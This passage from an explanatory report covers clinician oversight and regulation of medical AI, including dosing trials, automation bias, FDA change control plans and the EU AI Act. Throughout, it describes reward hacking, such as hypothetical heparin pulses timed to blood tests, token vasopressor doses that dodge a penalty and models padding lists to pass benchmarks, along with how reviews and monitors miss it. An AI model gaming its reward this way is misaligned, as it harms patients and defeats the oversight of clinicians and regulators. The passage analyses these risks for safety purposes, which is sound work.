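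Festor and colleagues found that doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Their eyes settled on each explanation 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more often after unsafe advice.

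Reading the explanations more closely might not have helped the doctors, because the researchers showed the same ones for a given patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The study therefore didn't test whether a good explanation would help doctors notice an unsafe dose. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their rating of each type was unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

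A wrong explanation for an AI recommendation can make clinicians' decisions worse. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses. The clinicians' average error against an expert panel fell from 1.14 units to 0.89 when they saw an AI dose and its explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanation with a nonsensical one, and the benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

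When a program hacks its reward or overvalues a dose, its explanation may accurately describe a mistaken estimate. If the program overrates a rarely used dose because four of the five patients given it survived, its explanation will be that the dose lowers the risk of death.

### Poor advice in complex cases

Advice can also be mediocre without being obviously dangerous. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a program that finds the 100 past cases most like the current patient. It calculates their death rate under each of up to twelve combinations of fluids and vasopressors, then recommends the combination with the lowest rate.

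On the records of 6,928 patients, the estimated value of the program's policy was 2.97 points higher than that of the original doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The estimate came from importance weighting, so the earlier doubts about that method apply.

The program's advantage over doctors disappeared in complex cases. When the plausible treatments for a patient differed widely, the program's estimated value was 1.43 points below the doctors'. When patients had abnormal results in many organ systems, it was 2.98 points below. Neither shortfall was statistically significant, but the program did significantly worse in both groups than in its other cases. Severe illness alone made no clear difference.

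Part of the problem may again be that the program picks treatments whose patients survived by luck. When doctors have treated similar patients in many different ways, each treatment's death rate is based on fewer people, so chance affects it more, and the program picks the treatment with the lowest rate.

The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 US critical care physicians, who each chose treatments for four to six of them. Physicians saw one of three kinds of advice and had no advice for one case. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating.

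| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made far better decisions than the program recommended. They also did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid, although the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to encourage independent thought. But no kind of advice was significantly better than none, so the experiment doesn't show that the program improved decisions.

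Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians often adjusted a poor recommendation instead of rejecting it. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid by fluids and vasopressors. When physicians saw only one recommendation and it was poor, they chose a treatment next to it on the grid 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice, although this increase could be due to chance. These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away.

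This kind of correction works when a good treatment is one step from the bad one. It would help less if a flawed reward had led the program to recommend something far from any good treatment. Physicians also copied the exact recommendation more often than they would have chosen it unprompted (26.8% compared with 8.0%), and there was no clear sign that they copied poor recommendations less often.

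### When the system is usually right

In the simulated ward, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only one in 1,000 were, a doctor who reviewed ten a day would see an unsafe one about every 100 working days. Challen and colleagues describe the likely result as automation complacency. People are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, or at the end of a shift. In a related problem, automation bias, people accept the machine's answer and stop looking for evidence against it.

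*Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how quickly trust can form. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

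These readers caught far fewer errors than the doctors in the simulated ward, perhaps because a wrong rating can look more plausible than an extreme dose. Reward hacking could easily produce plausible errors. For example, a system penalized for leaving low blood pressure untreated could recommend a token dose of vasopressor to avoid the penalty, and the dose would not alarm clinicians.

Training in the use of AI is not enough to stop doctors from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered suggestions with planted errors in three of the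 cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free suggestions.

Specific warnings seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them in a later trial with 72 doctors. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors without the warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers had planted the errors, which gave the other models a fair chance of detecting them, but a mistake that all the models shared would get a green light.

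Doctors could also train on cases where the AI gives bad advice. Draft FDA guidance on automated devices suggests that experiencing failures in training encourages critical thinking, according to a summary by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. A hospital that ran such sessions could measure how much of the bad advice its staff catch.

### Disagreement is not enough

To improve on doctors' decisions, a program must sometimes recommend something they would not have done, but a program with a hacked reward will do that too. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

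The vasopressin policy, which recommended the drug far more often than doctors had given it, is a real example. A doctor who saw one of these recommendations could not tell whether the program made it because the patient would benefit or because higher blood pressure earned reward.

When an AI's advice conflicts with familiar practice, doctors tend to favour familiar practice. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive care clinicians use advice from the AI Clinician. Seven ignored it throughout, and twelve accepted some parts and rejected others. Eight said they expected an AI to follow the guidelines. When the program suggested vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was not low, one clinician remarked, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI". The clinician may have been right, but no one could tell from the guidelines or the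 program's advice what was best for that patient.

Clinicians can do worse by rejecting good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about 100 patients, and the program's choice is better for 60 of them. If the doctor rejects 83% of the program's bad choices and 29% of its good ones, as in the simulated ward, 76 patients get the better treatment. If the doctor can't tell good choices from bad and rejects half of each, only 50 do, compared with 60 if the doctor accepts every choice.

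Doctors have better grounds for overruling a program when they have information it lacks. Eleven of the 24 clinicians wanted additional bedside information that the AI Clinician did not have, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs. A decision to give comfort care only is another good reason to overrule it. Without such a reason, someone has to compare outcomes under the doctor's choice and the program's, preferably in a randomised trial.

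A clinician's agreement with a recommendation doesn't prove that it is safe either. In the heparin example, each pulse could be a reasonable dose on its own, and only the timing over a whole day would reveal the exploit.

### Where nobody can review each decision

Clinicians cannot practically review every dose from an insulin pump that acts every five minutes. The physicians who judged the six complex sepsis cases took a median of 106 seconds for each. At that speed, reviewing one patient's 288 daily doses would take about eight and a half hours. The doctors in the eye-tracking study took 5.4 minutes per case, which is longer than the time between doses.

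For closed-loop devices, the checks have to happen before use and inside the device. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices With Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers their design and testing, including a fallback mode that the device enters when it detects a fault. The device may not detect a fault when its program is hacking its reward, because the reward stays high. It therefore also needs limits that don't depend on the reward, such as a filter that blocks insulin when glucose is low.

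Clinicians can still decide whether a device suits a patient, set its target and respond to alarms. Price wants regulators and hospitals to define limited roles like these while clinicians remain involved, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In the longer term, he wants regulators and hospitals to evaluate medical AI as a tool that has to work without constant supervision.

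Case-by-case review also fails when the harm is visible only across many patients. In the earlier example of a program that raises deaths from 10% to 11%, a doctor who treats 50 such patients a year would see one extra death every two years. Similarly, doctors who received risk scores from the cost program could not tell from any single score that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

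Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA* called for monitoring systems like those that track drugs' effects after approval. For a treatment program, the hospital would need to record each recommendation, what the doctor had planned, what the patient received and how the patient fared, including outcomes that the reward leaves out.

Comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with those whose doctors rejected it could mislead, because the same confounding that affects hospital records would affect the comparison. A hospital group could instead introduce the program on different wards at randomly chosen dates and compare all the patients on each ward, whether or not their doctors followed the advice.

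## How do regulators handle medical AI that changes after approval?

A trial on hospital wards tests the version of a program that was running at the time. If the maker retrains the program a month later, the hospital has evidence about a version it no longer uses. Regulators face the same difficulty because they traditionally review one fixed design and authorise it for sale, and the maker must apply again to change it significantly. This process suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could improve every month.

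### Updates from the maker and learning in use

Most changes to medical AI come from the maker, which retrains the model on new records, tests the result and sends the same version to every hospital. An adaptive device can also change itself during use, so the copies in different hospitals may diverge. If 200 hospitals each ran a copy that updated itself weekly, there could be 10,400 versions in a year. Regulators could not review each one, so they would have to judge the method of updating instead.

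No regulator is publicly known to have authorised a treatment device that keeps retraining its policy on the patients it treats. The Omnipod 5 and iLet insulin pumps come closest, but they adjust a user's settings using rules their makers have fixed. An exception could be hard to find, because public summaries of authorised devices leave out trade secrets.

### The US change control plan

In the United States, the FDA can authorise some changes to a device in advance. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. Under it, a maker no longer needs a new application for a significant change that follows a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

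The FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), that December, and the current version dates from August 2025. A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It explains whether the software or a person will make the change, whether it will affect every device or only some sites, and how often updates will happen.
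2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

The guidance is only advice, but makers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) warn in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that departing from the plan can make a device "adulterated or misbranded", and US law prohibits selling such devices.

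An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the new law. In its 2021 action plan for medical AI, the agency highlighted the maker's use of a change control plan. A faulty update to a dosing program may be harder to notice than one to this software, which might produce poor images that staff could recognise.

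The FDA will also consider plans for devices that update themselves. It suggests that makers define "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates and recommends that they discuss these with the agency before applying.

### A heparin program with a plan

Suppose a company sells a program that recommends heparin doses, and its plan lists two changes. The first gives the program a new input, the time until the next blood test. In the second, the company retrains the program every year to raise the share of aPTT results in the target range.

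The new input lets the program time its doses to the tests, and the retraining rewards it for doing so. Reviewers who considered each change separately could easily miss this, because both look like improvements. Knowing when a test is due could help the program judge how old its information is, and the FDA's guidance allows plans to include limited new inputs. The impact assessment is supposed to cover how changes affect one another, so if somebody thinks of the problem, the maker and the FDA have a chance to find it there.

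The entries in the table are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the maker might write | Would it stop the heparin pulses? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Raise tests in range from 70% to 75% | No, pulses help to meet the target |
| Test data | Use records from hospitals that supplied no training data | No, if the test uses the same measure |
| Safety criterion | No increase in bleeds or clots | Yes, if enough patients are treated with the new version |
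| Limit on updates | No dose more than 20% from what the original version would give | Partly, it would prevent the largest pulses |
| Monitoring | Restore the old version if harm increases | Only after patients have been harmed |

The separate test data protect against a model that has memorised its training records, but they don't show whether the score measures the right thing. Estimating the effect of new doses from old records also requires off-policy evaluation, so the estimates are subject to that method's weaknesses.

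A safety criterion is better, but it needs a large study. If 3% of patients normally have a serious bleed and the new version raises this to 4%, the maker would need about 5,300 patients on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. One of the questions in the FDA's guidance is whether testing on a database is enough to address the risks of a change, and for a new dosing policy it often wouldn't be.

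In one hypothetical example in the guidance, the maker of a ventilator program retrains it to recommend less variable settings for patients with a particular condition. A program could achieve that by recommending nearly the same settings for everyone, whether or not they were good for the patient. The criteria in the example are suitably broad because the maker must also check the new version against patients' outcomes and adverse events, using limits written into the plan.

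The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the previous version and the original, to guard against gradual decline. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could be 2 percentage points worse, the fifth update could pass despite being 10 points worse than the original.

Other rules limit how the maker can game the test. If a version fails for a reason connected with the plan, the maker must record the failure and must not release that version. In the ventilator example, the maker needs a new application if it judges the new version against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it can't switch to an easier test after seeing the results.

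### Software that needs no authorisation

Some programs that advise doctors don't need a plan because they are not legally medical devices. In 2016, Congress excluded decision support software that meets four criteria. Roughly, it must not analyse medical images or continuous signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a health professional, and must let that professional review the basis for its recommendations. A maker of exempt software can retrain it without asking the FDA.

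The FDA interpreted these criteria more generously in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the main changes in the first version. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate".

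The FDA applies the same leniency to some risk scores. For example, a program needs no authorisation to predict a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does need review if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

A program that recommends a single heparin dose for the coming hour would probably still need authorisation, because several doses are often reasonable and the decision is urgent. Authorisation might not be needed for a program that lists possible starting doses for a doctor to consider. To meet the fourth criterion, its maker could summarise the program's general logic or methods. The maker could mention that the program learned from hospital records but not explain how the reward was calculated.

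Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the old guidance had argued that some of its conditions had no basis in law. Covington also considers the FDA's overall approach to single recommendations unchanged. There is some evidence that requiring several options offered little protection, since physicians in the sepsis experiment did no worse with one recommendation than with two or three.

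In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) worry that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without FDA review. They argue that medical AI needs to be more cautious and better at recognising when to ask for help, but that companies may have little incentive to build such systems unless regulators press them to. They also want companies to share data with independent researchers.

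They are partly concerned about autonomous tools, such as a chatbot that renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot. The decision support exemption doesn't cover these, because exempt software has to advise a health professional. Their argument is stronger for software that does advise professionals. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA has sometimes been too strict about low-risk software, also ask whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They note that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Even validation might not be enough, because the cost program predicted its target accurately and still gave Black patients less access to care.

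### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The agency has not said whether its existing legal powers would cover the paper's ideas.

Few such devices have reached the FDA. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one, UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines what the device does. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, which could still be true if UpDoc was not yet on sale.

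The paper would rate each function of a device by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A score for the risk of heart problems |
| Gives information that directs action | Strong advice to seek emergency care |
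| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starting a set of medical orders that a clinician oversees |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

The possible harm also matters. Prescribing those antibiotics would count as less risky than starting a clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same level of supervision. Advice on adjusting insulin would rank as high risk, even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive.

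The FDA is also considering testing these devices somewhat as doctors are tested. The maker would first benchmark up to ten abilities, such as recognising an emergency, expressing uncertainty and staying within the device's intended role. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, this could mean running the device on past cases, alongside normal care with its output hidden, or in a randomised trial.

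Some benchmarks could expose the reward hacking found in medical language models. The FDA wants to test whether a device resists giving too much reassurance, which might reveal a model that has learned to please patients. Other benchmarks could fail to detect reward hacking. For example, one measures how complete a list of possible diagnoses is, so a model trained to pad its lists could score well.

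If developers train on the same kinds of questions and rubrics, the benchmark becomes a proxy reward. Language models may also act as judges if they are as independent of the maker and the model's developer as the FDA expects. But separate judges can share weaknesses, as they did in the programming experiment by Wong and colleagues.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most important question is whether regulators should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. After release, makers might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for falling performance. A change control plan could cover some updates.

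This would help with failures that appear only in use or after an update. But a model that exploits flaws in a benchmark before release will probably do so again when the maker repeats the test. Sampling can also miss rare problems. If one conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, clinicians who review 500 have a 39% chance of seeing an example, which they would then have to recognise. They would need to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one.

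The model can also change without the device maker's involvement, because many of these devices use a language model from another company, which may update it at any time. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA asks how makers would detect and control such changes. For instance, the April 2025 ChatGPT update could have made a medical product using the same model more flattering without any change by its maker.

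Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared, strongly favours relying less on studies before release and more on monitoring afterwards. It argues that studies before release test only one version of a device and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Its clients would benefit from the change, but it is right that such studies test only one version.

Lenz (2026) is more doubtful in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them, and the monitoring might require new legal powers. Lenz also observes that the paper doesn't explain how makers should derive the criteria a device must meet. This is a serious omission for a system trained on rewards, because a system that has hacked its reward can pass a test based on the wrong criteria.

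The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rating a device's risk by its independence and the harm it could cause, but wants objective rules for placing devices in risk categories. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. It also objects to describing a device as generally "competent" and prefers tests of specific tasks.

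Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has proposed separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks Congress should neither treat these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

### Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan

The European Union regulates medical devices under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Makers of the highest-risk devices, which include closed-loop systems, need a notified body's approval for later changes that could affect safety or performance. The law as originally passed has no equivalent of the US plan.

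The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk AI, including AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. Two provisions deal directly with systems that keep learning. Makers must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. A change that the maker specified in advance and included in the original assessment does not count as a "substantial modification", so it does not require a new assessment under the Act, though it may still need approval under device law.

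The rule on feedback loops fits self-fulfilling predictions well, because the model's output corrupts its own training data. It fits the heparin pulses less well, because a program could learn to give them even from accurate records. The problem there is in what the reward measures.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The EU could then introduce similar requirements through device law.

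The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, started the AI Airlock programme in 2024. Companies test selected products under the regulator's supervision to find out what evidence the rules should require, but taking part does not authorise a product for sale. One early participant, Newton's Tree, worked on monitoring AI after hospitals start using it. The programme could be a good place to study reward hacking, because the regulator and the maker can examine a problem together before anyone has written a rule about it.

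In 2020, Japan introduced a system for planned changes, known as IDATEN. A maker asks the regulator to confirm a plan for improving an approved device, and can then notify the regulator of each planned change instead of applying for a new approval. Unlike in the United States, the regulator reviews the plan in a separate procedure from the device's approval.

### Does anyone check the reward?

The AI Act comes closest to requiring makers to disclose what they trained a system to maximise. It requires their technical documentation to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for". Notified bodies and authorities can examine this documentation, but makers don't have to publish it.

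The FDA's guidance on change control plans recommends that makers identify the objective of retraining and explain any planned change to the loss function, which is the score that training tries to minimise. Outside researchers may never see this information. Obermeyer and colleagues found the cost program's flaw partly because they had access to its objective.

| Rules | Disclose the training objective? | Test whether maximising it causes harm? | Limit exploration? |
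|---|---|---|---|
| US change control plan | Recommended, to the FDA | No specific test | Suggested limits cover automatic updates, not experiments |
| US exempt decision support | No specific requirement | No | No |
| EU device law | No specific requirement | Only through general safety and clinical evidence | Through rules on clinical studies |
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Yes, in technical documentation | Only through general risk management | No specific limit |

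The AI Airlock sets no requirements of its own, and Japan's system focuses on planned changes, not on rewards.

Disclosure alone would not expose the heparin pulses. A maker could truthfully report that it trained the program to keep aPTT tests in range, and this would sound sensible to many reviewers. Regulators could also ask makers to list ways the program could raise its score without helping the patient, then test for them using outcomes that the score leaves out. The FDA already asks makers in its guidance how their chosen measures show that a modified device is safe, so it could add this request without prescribing a particular reward.

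### When an experiment becomes a trial

An authorised plan for updating a program does not allow a company to experiment on patients. If a company varies heparin doses to find out which work best, it is probably running a clinical investigation. The FDA notes in its guidance that data collection may come under US rules on informed consent, ethics review and studies of experimental devices. For an unauthorised device that poses a significant risk, the company generally needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board before starting the study.

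US rules may leave a gap for devices already on sale. A study generally does not need FDA approval if it uses an authorised device according to its label. If the label allows a range of heparin doses and the program randomly varies its choices within that range, the company might not need the FDA's permission for the study, although the rules on consent and ethics review could still apply. The company might also argue that the variation is how the device works and that it is not running a study.

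In the EU, a company that studies an authorised device within its intended purpose must notify the authorities if the study adds invasive or burdensome procedures. Extra blood tests to measure the effect of each heparin dose could count. A program that learned only from routine tests might avoid this requirement, even though the heparin doses would be more dangerous than extra blood tests.
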